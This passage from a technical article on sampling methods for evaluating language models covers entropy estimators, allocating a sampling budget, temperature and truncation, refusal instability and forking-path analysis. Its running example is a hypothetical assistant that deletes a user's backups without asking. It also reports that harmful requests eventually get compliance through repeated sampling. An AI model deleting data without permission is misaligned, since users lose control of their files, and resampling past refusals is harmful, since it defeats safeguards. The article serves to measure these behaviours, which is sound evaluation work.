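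The reference value is an estimate from a finite sample and may be slightly low. The correction can also overestimate entropy. For three questions, a very rare second meaning appeared by chance among the first ten draws, and the hybrid counted it as evidence of many more, giving an entropy about ten times the reference. With 20 draws, the corrected entropy is probably the better estimate on average, but the observed counts should appear next to it.

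### Bayesian estimates and adaptive sampling

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses log-probabilities to get more information from each draw. The method starts with a range of plausible distributions over meanings, updates it with each draw, and then averages the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. The initial estimate of how many meanings a question's answers are likely to have comes from a separate set of 200 questions.

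The probability of each sampled reply gives a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. In the Paris example, one draw of "Paris" with a recorded probability of 0.5 shows that at least half of all answers mean Paris. The method can therefore work with a single draw. If that draw has a probability near 1, the entropy must be near 0.

The number of samples can also vary by question. The software keeps sampling until the posterior variance of the entropy is small enough, so it draws fewer samples for questions with consistent answers than for difficult ones.

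Ciosek and colleagues tested the method with three models on four datasets, using 800 questions for each combination. They measured how well the entropy separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Draws per question | Mean AUROC, counting | Mean AUROC, Bayesian | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.016 |

These averages are for fixed sample counts. With adaptive counts, the method reportedly needed 59% as many draws as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC.

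The method helps most when there are very few draws and the answers are short. A 300-token reply has such a low probability that its lower bound is practically zero, so the estimate depends on the counts and the prior.

The stopping rule also works better for estimating entropy than for checking safety. Five identical replies may be enough to conclude that the entropy is low. But a reply type that never appeared in five draws could still have a probability as high as 45%, by the same 95% bound. A researcher looking for a rare deletion should not stop early just because the first replies agree.

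### Evidential semantic entropy

Rescaling the probabilities of the sampled replies to total 1 discards useful information about how much probability the sample missed. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about whose coronation a march was written for. In one scenario, the five sampled answers have a combined probability of 0.8. In the other, each probability is half as large, so the total is 0.4. The rescaled probabilities are identical, so the standard formula gives 1.07 nats for both.

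Their method, EVSE, keeps the missing probability and divides it equally among all the meanings it considers, including one called "other". It also allows for vague answers. "Queen Elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or someone else, so EVSE splits its probability between the two. The entropy is then 1.27 nats in the first scenario and 1.52 in the second.

The 40 EVSE experiments paired each of ten models with each of four datasets, using 500 questions per dataset and five sampled answers per question. EVSE beat each of seven other methods in significantly more than half of the experiments, but the individual gains were modest. Compared with ordinary semantic entropy, it raised AUROC, averaged over the four datasets, from 0.802 to 0.817 for Llama-2-7b and from 0.782 to 0.795 for falcon-40b-instruct.

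The method only suits short answers, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge, because the missing probability is that of unsampled wordings. In the earlier version of the server example with log-probabilities, the 20 sampled wordings had a combined probability of about 0.05. EVSE would spread the other 0.95 evenly and give 1.38 nats, almost the maximum for three types plus "other". It would give nearly the same result if the assistant had asked for permission in every long reply, provided the "decline" and "delete" types were still listed, so counting reply types is more informative here.

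### Using known branch probabilities

For long replies, log-probabilities are more useful when they apply to a single early token. Suppose the first token after some prefix is "The" with probability 0.8 and "Deleting" with probability 0.2. The model deletes the backups in 5% of replies that begin with "The" and 90% of those that begin with "Deleting". The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 22%.

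With 40 ordinary draws, the standard error of this rate is 6.5 percentage points. Much of it comes from chance variation in how many draws happen to start with "Deleting", although the model has already given that probability exactly. The researcher can instead force each first token in turn, sample 20 continuations after it, and weight the results:

$$\hat P = \sum_b w_b \hat r_b, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \sum_b \frac{w_b^2\, r_b(1-r_b)}{K_b}$$

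Here *w*<sub>*b*</sub> is the probability of branch *b*, *r*<sub>*b*</sub> is its deletion rate and *K*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of draws from it. Bigelow and colleagues use the same variance formula and further reduce the sampling needed by smoothing results across neighbouring token positions. In the example, the standard error falls to 4.1 points. Ordinary sampling would need about 101 draws to match that.

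Neyman allocation improves on an equal split by giving each branch draws in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here that means about 30 and 10 draws, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The researcher doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, so a different paper titled *Position* (2025), on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes estimating them from a small pilot sample. But a pilot of five draws will miss a behaviour with a 5% rate 77% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the branch gets no further draws. Setting a minimum number of draws per branch avoids this.

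If both branches had the same deletion rate of 22%, splitting the 40 draws equally would raise the standard error from 6.5 to 7.6 points, because it would take too many draws from the less likely branch. Sampling one branch more often than the model would and correcting with weights is a form of importance sampling. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) explains that such estimates are correct on average, but their variance can be higher or lower than with ordinary sampling.

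The researcher also needs a service that returns the probabilities and lets the model continue from a chosen token. The weights must be processed probabilities. The method doesn't work if the model uses hidden reasoning that differs between draws.

### Dividing a budget among conversations, turns and draws

Deployment Simulation sampled one reply for each of many conversation prefixes to estimate rates across all conversations. Sampling more replies at one turn is no substitute for sampling more prefixes, because those replies all share the same user, request and files.

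Suppose a researcher samples *N* conversations, *R* turns from each and *K* replies at each turn. If the conversations are independent and the turns are a random selection from each, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{conv}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{turn}}}{NR} + \frac{V_{\text{draw}}}{NRK}$$

The three terms are the variation between conversations, between turns of the same conversation, and between draws at the same turn. Only a larger *N* reduces all three.

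Take an overall deletion rate of 25%, with hypothetical variances of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.1475. Each row of the table uses 200 replies.

| Conversations | Turns from each | Draws per turn | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 17.8 |

The last row is the ten-turn conversation with 20 draws per turn described earlier. It covers that conversation in detail but gives very little information about the others. In the fourth row, 200 replies from ten conversations are only about as informative as 40 replies from 40 conversations. Even unlimited draws at those ten turns would leave a standard error of 6.3 points.

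*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for two levels. With a fixed number of responses and as many prompts as needed, one response per prompt is best. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in an example from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. A design that used two thirds of its budget to repeat the same questions had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that spread the budget over more questions and prompt wordings. The proportions may differ for assistants' behaviour, so a pilot study has to measure them. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) did this for AI agents that search for information, with three similar levels. It used 96 questions, two runs per question and five readings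 of the evidence from each run to forecast the precision of other designs.

The interval must also account for the grouping of replies by conversation. Applying the Wilson formula to 200 replies from ten conversations would treat them as 200 independent observations and make the interval far too narrow. The usual correction is to calculate standard errors by cluster (here, each conversation), but Bowyer and colleagues found that this also fails on small datasets. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate.

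There are good reasons to take several draws per prefix all the same. New conversations may be expensive, for example if each one needs a fresh copy of a server. Leaving turns aside, the best number of draws is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{conv}}}{c_{\text{draw}}} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{draw}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

where *c*<sub>conv</sub> is the cost of setting up a conversation, *c*<sub>draw</sub> is the cost of a reply and *V*<sub>between</sub> is the variance between prefixes. If a set-up costs as much as ten replies, the figures above (with *V*<sub>between</sub> = 0.04) give about six draws per prefix. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a paper on training models, uses a more cautious bound under which the best number grows with the cost ratio to the power 2/3. In both cases it grows more slowly than the cost.

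A second draw from each prefix can also show whether a rate of 100 in 100,000 comes from a few prefixes that always trigger the behaviour or from a small chance at every prefix. With 100,000 prefixes, the behaviour would occur in both draws at about 100 prefixes in the first case and probably at none in the second, where the expected number is 0.1.

Software can also choose during the test which prefixes to sample more. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested a rule of this kind on four benchmarks. When the total number of draws equaled the number of prompts, the rule sampled every prompt in one benchmark, about two thirds in two others and 26% in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. The estimates for the unsampled prompts came entirely from the initial assumptions. Sampling every prompt in JailbreakBench took four times as many draws, so a researcher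 limited to an average of fewer than four draws per prefix should first draw one reply from every prefix.

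## How temperature and truncated sampling change the spread

Each estimate in the previous section applies only to one temperature and one truncation rule. With other settings, the same model and prefix can have a deletion rate many times higher or lower, and more draws won't correct for this.

Temperature acts on each token separately. If the model gives token *v* a probability of *p*(*v*), sampling at temperature *T* draws it with probability

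$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the assistant in the server example has to answer in one word, and the model gives "ask" 0.90, "delete" 0.08 and "decline" 0.02. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, and dividing by their total gives 0.992, 0.008 and 0.0005. At a temperature of 1.5, the exponent is 2/3 and the probabilities are 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06. The model is therefore about 20 times as likely to answer "delete" at 1.5 as at 0.5.

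A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, so without truncation the draws come from the model's own distribution. These settings suit comparisons between two models and studies of how training changed one of them. A company that runs its assistant at 0.7 with top-p sampling needs draws at those settings, because its users receive replies from that distribution. A rate measured at one of these settings can't replace a rate measured at the other, so a report should give the settings next to every rate.

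Lowering the temperature can make the most common type of reply less common. Suppose an assistant's reply about deleting backups can begin with "May" (0.3), "Should" (0.3) or "Deleting" (0.4), and the first two always lead to a request for permission. At a temperature of 1, the assistant asks 60% of the time and deletes the backups 40% of the time. At 0.5 the deletion rate rises to 47%, and near 0 it reaches 100%, because "Deleting" is the most likely single token. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 for safety could therefore make the assistant delete the backups more often.

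### Sharpening tokens or whole replies

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next token and rescales the results at every step. This generally gives a different distribution from squaring the probability of each whole reply and then rescaling. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the belief that the two are equivalent as a common misconception.

Suppose a reply starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). Ten equally likely endings can follow A, so each of those replies has a probability of 0.06. Only one ending can follow B, so that reply has a probability of 0.4. Sampling each token at temperature 0.5 squares the first token's probabilities before rescaling them, so A comes up with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies instead gives A a total of 10 × 0.06², or 0.036, against 0.16 for B, so A's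 share is only 18%.

The two methods differ in when they rescale. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, token sampling at temperature *T* gives a reply the probability

$$P_T(y \mid h) = \frac{P(y \mid h)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid h, y_{<t})^{1/T}$$

The divisor depends on the reply's path. In the example, *Z* is 0.52 at the first position on every path, but at the second position it is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Squaring the probabilities of A's ten endings reduces their total to 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 restores it to 1. Whole-reply sharpening instead divides every reply by the same constant, so it favours openings that lead to a few very likely replies. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), whole-reply sharpening is equivalent to low-temperature sampling with a correction for what may follow each token, and it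 matches ordinary low-temperature sampling at the last token.

In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of sharpening on MATH500, a set of maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8% at a temperature of 1 and 62.8% at 0.25. With their method, which approximates raising the probabilities of whole replies to the fourth power, it solved 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as with ordinary sampling.

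Whole-reply sharpening would be a poor way to study how often an assistant deletes files, because it favors reply types that have few wordings. In the earlier example with log-probabilities, each delete command had a probability of 0.01 and each other reply had a probability of one in a million. If every wording of a type is equally likely, the 25% probability of deleting is spread over 25 commands, and the 65% probability of asking is spread over 650,000 wordings. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies would raise the deletion rate from 25% to 99.97%, although the model's own probabilities of deleting and asking would not have changed.

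### Replies that truncation removes

When the vocabulary is large, a high temperature can shift most of the probability to unlikely tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. At a temperature of 2, the leading token's probability falls below 1%. Real distributions are less extreme, but this effect is why systems often combine temperature with truncation.

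Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Min-p, a newer rule, drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In each case, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

*DiffSampling* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) compares these rules on a sentence about "computer systems that can", which a small model had to continue. The most likely next tokens were "generate" (37.3%) and "produce" (25.0%). Top-p at 0.9 kept a comma (0.339%) but removed "read" (0.325%). Min-p at 0.1 kept only four words and discarded 27% of the total probability. The cutoff can thus separate tokens with almost equal probabilities, and it may remove a sensible word.

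Software typically applies the temperature before truncating, so the temperature also affects how many tokens remain. The next table shows the effect of top-p at 0.95 on the one-word answers.

| Temperature | "Ask" | "Delete" | "Decline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 78.2% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

At 0.5, "ask" alone has more than 95% of the probability, so the other two answers disappear. At 1.5 all three survive.

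Truncation gives a reply zero probability if any of its tokens falls outside the permitted set at its position. If truncation removes an average of 1% of the probability at each position, only about 5% of 300-token replies sampled without truncation would contain no removed token (0.99<sup>300</sup>). Most of the excluded replies differ from a permitted one only in wording, but some may contain an action that has no other likely wording.

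If 3,000 truncated draws contain no deletion, the upper bound of about 0.1% from the earlier table applies to users who get the same settings, but not to the model's own distribution, where the deletion rate could be 4%.

A small change to the prefix can also bring the behaviour back abruptly. Suppose "ask" has a probability of 0.96 and "delete" has 0.04. Top-p at 0.95 keeps only "ask". If an extra line of instructions changes the probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06, top-p keeps both, and the deletion rate jumps from 0 to 6% even though the model's probability of "delete" rose by only two percentage points. Untruncated samples or raw log-probabilities would have shown how close the assistant was to this threshold.

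### Reweighting replies to another temperature

With log-probabilities, a researcher can sometimes use draws from one temperature to estimate rates at another. Each reply gets a weight equal to its probability at the target temperature *T* divided by its probability at the temperature *S* used for sampling:

$$w_i = \frac{P_T(y^{(i)} \mid h)}{P_S(y^{(i)} \mid h)}, \qquad \hat P(c \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

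The second formula estimates the share of reply type *c*. Suppose the researcher draws 20 one-word answers at a temperature of 1.5 and gets 16 "ask", 3 "delete" and 1 "decline". To estimate the rates at a temperature of 1, the researcher gives each "ask" a weight of 0.90/0.782, or 1.15, each "delete" a weight of 0.51, and the "decline" a weight of 0.32. The weighted share of deletions is 7.6%, close to the true 8%, whereas the unweighted share is 15%.

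For longer replies, the researcher also needs *Z* at every position, and each *Z* depends on the entire vocabulary. When the target temperature is below 1, a list of the top tokens from a sample at temperature 1 may be enough. The five-token list in the section on log-probabilities left out 3% of the probability, and no missing token had more than 2%. At a target temperature of 0.5, the missing tokens can add at most 0.0006 to a total of about 0.434. When the target is above 1, the many unlisted tokens gain weight, and a short list may leave out most of *Z*.

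Uneven weights waste draws, because a few replies dominate the estimate. The effective sample size measures the loss. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) defines it as the number of draws from the target distribution that would give the same error as the weighted sample. The usual approximation is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

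The effective sample size equals *K* when all weights are the same, and falls towards 1 when a single reply has almost all the weight. For the 20 one-word answers it is 18.6, so reweighting reduces it only slightly.

Long replies are much harder to reweight because their weights are products over all their tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the log-weights of whole replies are roughly normally distributed. A sample of 20 replies would then have an effective size of about 18 if the replies were ten tokens long, 7 at 100 tokens and 1 at 300 tokens. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.9 could cause that much variation per token.

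*Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a paper on training models to reproduce whole-reply sharpening, gives figures for a larger change, raising the probability of each whole reply to the fourth power. The researchers first considered reweighting candidates drawn at a temperature of 1. The log-weights varied by about 4.6 nats per token, or 37 nats over 64 tokens. With 16 candidates, the effective sample size was 1 from the first block of 64 tokens onward. Drawing the candidates at a temperature of 0.25 raised the effective sample size to between 6 and 10.

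Azizi and colleagues prove that 1/α is the best temperature for drawing candidates when the aim is to sample whole replies in proportion to their probability raised to the power α and the method can't look ahead. At this temperature, the choice of token doesn't affect the weight at that step. The weights still diverge because *Z* differs between candidates, some of which pass through positions where the model is less sure of the next token. When the effective sample size falls too far, their software duplicates candidates with high weights and discards those with low weights. It also increases the exponent gradually so that these differences don't decide the outcome in the first few tokens.

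A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is good. If the researcher draws 20 one-word answers at temperature 0.5 and reweights them to temperature 1, all 20 will be "ask" about 85% of the time. The weights are then identical, so the effective sample size is 20, the maximum, but the estimated deletion rate is 0 instead of 8%. Reweighting works better from a higher temperature to a lower one, because the flatter distribution covers the replies that matter. Reweighting can't restore anything that truncation removed.

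When the first few tokens settle the reply type, the researcher can limit the damage by computing the weight over those tokens alone. If samples already exist at several temperatures, *Importance Tempering* (2007) gives a way to combine the separate estimates, using the proportions that maximise the effective sample size. For long replies with no early deciding token, sampling again at the temperature of interest is usually better.

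### The best temperature for detecting errors

Researchers who use the spread of replies to predict wrong answers can choose whichever temperature best separates right answers from wrong ones, even if users receive replies sampled with different settings. Kuhn and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues used 1.

Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, found that no single temperature was best in every case. They tested semantic entropy and four other uncertainty scores with four models and four question-answering datasets. With Falcon-40B, semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of maths problems. With Falcon-7B-Instruct, it worked best at 1.0 on TriviaQA.

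One alternative to using a single temperature is to draw five answers to each question at five different temperatures, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0. On average, this mixture's AUROC was 3.77% below that of an "oracle", the fixed temperature that did best on the test questions themselves. The temperature with the best average on other models and datasets scored 5.34% below the oracle, and a randomly chosen temperature scored 5.85% below it. The mixture beat the temperature with the best average in 63% of cases.

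Cecere and colleagues describe this as statistical parity with the oracle. That is generous, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show there is none. For one score, based on asking the model whether its own answer is true, the mixture reached an AUROC of 0.44 on biomedical questions with Falcon-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.62 for the oracle. The results do support using the mixture when there are no labelled answers for tuning a temperature.

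The mixture isn't suitable for measuring how often a model does something, because its five draws come from five distributions. For the one-word answers, it would give an average deletion rate of 2.7%, but the rate at a temperature of 1 is 8%.

If labelled answers are available, the researcher can fit the temperature instead. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues did this for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (AISTATS 2026). They also measured calibration, which most earlier work on semantic entropy had ignored. A model is calibrated if answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. A score can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated, for example if it is always too high.

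The researchers adjusted only the temperature, to minimise a loss on the tokens of reference answers. They then drew ten answers per question at the fitted temperature and grouped them by meaning. The next table gives the AUROC of counting-based semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B, with the final answer taken from the group with the highest model confidence.

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
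|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The fitted temperature also generally improved calibration and usually beat a more complex method that learns a separate temperature for every token position. Lamb and colleagues think the complex method uses its flexibility on filler words that don't affect an answer's meaning. There were exceptions, such as on Natural Questions, where the fitted temperature did slightly worse than 0.5 with one of their other confidence measures.

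These questions all have short answers that are clearly right or wrong, but a request to free disk space has no reference answer to fit a temperature to. Even if it did, a calibrated temperature would make the model's confidence match its accuracy, which is a different aim from describing the replies users receive.

### Refusals that flip

Safety tests often sample one reply to each harmful request and record whether the model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) checked how often that result changes with the random seed and temperature. Four open-weight models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

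Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. The next table gives the same share for the five replies at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

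A flip rate depends on the number of replies sampled as well as on the model. A request with a 5% chance of compliance and a 95% chance of refusal would flip in about 23% of samples of five replies and 64% of samples of 20. Larsen's percentages can therefore be compared only with flip rates based on the same number of replies. The share of each request's replies that received each label would be easier to interpret.

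Many flips were also milder than a change from refusing to complying. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate across 20 replies was 24.9%, but it fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, 89% of them had fewer than 16 of 20 replies with the same label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

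Higher temperatures made refusals less consistent but didn't make full compliance more common overall. The rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1. Larsen suggests that replies at this temperature may have been less coherent and so less useful to someone with a harmful aim. By contrast, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing settings such as the temperature substantially raised the rate of harmful replies. The direction of the effect probably depends on the model, the requests and whether the judge counts a garbled answer as harmful.

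A persistent user can exploit even occasional compliance. Larsen found at least one fully compliant reply in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%. Among those, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two. That median leaves out every combination with no compliance in 20 replies, so it doesn't describe a typical harmful request.

At a temperature of 0, some flips probably come from the small numerical differences mentioned earlier. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. The judge also added some noise because it ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen gave five identical replies to 154 requests, but for nine of those requests the judge didn't give all five replies the same label.

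Commercial services have the same problem. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that accuracy varied by up to 15% over ten runs of eight tasks, using five hosted models with settings that should have made them deterministic. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* studies one likely cause, how a server groups requests into batches. In a local test, 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batching, compared with 0.14% of labels for ordinary capabilities. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore reduces the spread but doesn't guarantee a single reply, and it doesn't show how often the model would refuse at the settings its users have.

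One reply per request was still fairly reliable at low temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply's label matched the majority label of the five replies at the same temperature in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat too high because the single reply was one of the five.

Reasoning models add another source of flips, since the temperature also affects the reasoning before the reply. To separate variation in the reasoning from variation in the reply, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled five chains of thought for each request and then five replies after each chain. If the replies agree within a chain but differ between chains, the reasoning determined whether the model would refuse.

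### When the provider fixes the temperature

Some services don't let researchers vary the temperature. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, have to run without a temperature setting and return no log-probabilities. Researchers can still send these models repeated requests to see what users of the same interface receive, but they can't measure how the refusal rate changes with temperature or tell whether truncation is excluding a reply. Without log-probabilities, they can't reweight the sampled replies either.

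In such cases, a researcher should record the settings as unknown rather than assume a temperature of 1. The provider could also change them without notice, which would look the same from outside as a change to the model. Resampling a fixed set of prefixes every few weeks would at least detect that the reply distribution had changed.

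## Where inside a reply the alternatives diverge

Twenty draws from the same prefix show that the assistant deletes the backups about a quarter of the time, but not which words lead to the deletion. Two replies can share their first ten words and end differently because of the eleventh. A forking point is a position where the choice of token sharply changes which outcome follows. To find one, a researcher has to sample from inside the reply as well as from its start.

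### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method for this called Forking Paths Analysis:

1. Generate one base reply, usually by always taking the most likely token, and record the top tokens and their probabilities at each position.
2. At every position, list the tokens with a probability of at least 5%, including the one in the base reply.
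3. For each listed token, keep the base reply up to that position, add the token and draw 30 continuations.
4. Classify the outcome of each continuation. In the experiments, a second language model extracted the final answers.
5. Average the outcomes at each position, weighting each token's continuations by the token's probability, as in the earlier example with "The" and "Deleting".
6. Plot the averages along the reply and look for sudden changes.

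Suppose the base reply in the server example is "The old backups take up most of the disk. I can delete them if you agree." The table gives hypothetical results for two positions.

| Reply so far | Next token | Probability | Continuations that delete without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old backups | take | 0.50 | 25% |
| | use | 0.35 | 25% |
| | occupy | 0.15 | 25% |
| … the disk. I | can | 0.70 | 5% |
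| | will | 0.22 | 98% |
| | cannot | 0.08 | 0% |

The choice of verb in the first sentence doesn't affect whether the backups are deleted, but the word after "I" largely determines it. The average deletion rate, weighted by token probability, is 25% at both positions. After "I", the most likely word (probability 0.70) leads to deletion 5% of the time and the second most likely (0.22) leads to it 98% of the time, and 0.70 × 5% plus 0.22 × 98% is about 25%. The plotted deletion rate therefore stays flat until one token after the fork, where every continuation begins with "I can" and the rate drops to 5%.

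An unlikely alternative token can lead to a very different outcome but barely change this curve. Bigelow and colleagues therefore also compute *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, the total probability at position *t* of all tokens whose outcomes differ strongly from those of the base token. The chance of sampling along the whole base reply without drawing any such token is the product of (1 − *h*<sub>*t*</sub>) over all positions. In the server example, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is 0.30 after "I", so the chance is 70% if *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is zero everywhere else.

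They analysed replies from a version of GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions per task. A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 63% of replies on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, and around 30% on two sets of maths problems and a set of multi-step factual questions. It found one in 7% of short stories and in none of the replies to a simple coin-flip puzzle.

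In one factual question, the correct answer was the actress Robin Tunney, which was also the most common outcome until the 34th token. There the base reply wrongly named Mia Sara as the actress born on 19 June 1972, and nearly all continuations from then on gave Mia Sara as the final answer. Some forks were in less obvious places. In a maths problem, the most likely answer changed at an opening bracket before a detail that the solution didn't need.

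The average chance of getting through a reply without drawing a token that strongly changed the outcome was only 13% to 33%, depending on the task. These figures may be too low, because with 30 continuations per token some large differences will be due to chance. The coin-flip puzzle averaged 20% even though it had no sudden changes. The paper also describes weighting each sampled continuation by its probability, which can let a few likely continuations dominate the result, as the short delete commands did earlier.

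The method also uses about a million tokens per base reply. Even without rivals, a 200-token reply needs 30 continuations at each of 200 positions, averaging about 100 tokens each, for a total of 600,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the reply quadruples the total.

### High entropy without a fork

Looking for positions where the next-token distribution has high entropy takes much less compute, since the model computes this distribution anyway. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) defines "forking tokens" as the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, with a cutoff of 0.672. In the server example, the entropy is 1.00 nats at the verb and 0.78 at the word after "I". Both positions would count as forks, and the verb would rank higher even though the choice there is between harmless synonyms.

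Entropy can also be low at a token where replies diverge in an important way. If "can" had a probability of 0.94 and "will" had 0.06, the entropy would be only 0.23, but 6% of replies would still continue with "will", which nearly always leads to deleting the backups.

In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) found the synonym problem in real output. Their models had to judge whether two numbers in company reports referred to the same fact, and at some high-entropy positions the choice was only between words like "company" and "company's". They therefore tested the five highest-entropy positions in each reply by swapping in each of the three most likely other tokens and drawing ten continuations from each. They counted a position as a fork if more than half the continuations from any one replacement ended in a different answer.

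This test removes many false forks, but it can't find real forks with low entropy. It also has no comparison group. In the server example, 35% of continuations don't end in a request for permission, whichever verb comes first. At that rate, Pang and colleagues' test with two replacements would count the verb as a fork about 18% of the time by chance alone. Drawing continuations from the original token too, as in Forking Paths Analysis, would show that the swap had no effect.

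*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the entropy of tokens in a chain of thought with their function. Most tokens used to plan the next steps had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used this way. Most of the other high-entropy tokens only varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation. The comparison doesn't measure how much each token affected the answer.

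Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the choice of one token affects the outcome in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*. They used 500 maths problems that a small Qwen3 model solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one solution to each problem, they picked a position from the 5% with the highest entropy, then drew 128 continuations from every token with a probability of at least 1% at that position. The gap in success rate between the best and worst token averaged 7.3 percentage points and was at most 14.1 points in 90% of cases.

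Even these small gaps probably overstate the real differences. Each position had about five candidate tokens. If all five led to the right answer exactly half the time, the best and worst of five samples of 128 would still differ by about 10 points on average. With a success rate of 90%, they would differ by about 6 points. So at most of these positions, the choice of token probably mattered little.

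Entropy is still useful for deciding where to look first. Karan and Du's method for sharpening whole replies repeatedly cuts a reply and resamples the rest. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) modified it in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*. They look for sudden rises in entropy rather than high entropy, because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. They tested this on MATH500 problems by resampling 16 times from each of five positions with large rises and five with very small ones. Continuations diverged more after the large rises.

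*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) uses a related shortcut to save computation. The method generates the first 2,048 tokens of a solution, finds the position where the model is least confident, draws 32 continuations from there and takes a majority vote. It used up to 30% fewer tokens than drawing 32 complete solutions, with broadly similar accuracy. These results don't show that the chosen position was a fork, because continuing from an unimportant position would also avoid regenerating the opening.

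### Forking Fast

Curves from Forking Paths Analysis often look jagged, but much of this is sampling noise rather than real changes in the likely answer. If the true rate of an outcome is 50% at two neighbouring positions and the researcher draws 30 continuations at each, the measured rates will differ by more than 25 points about 5% of the time. A 200-token reply with no forks would therefore show about ten such jumps.

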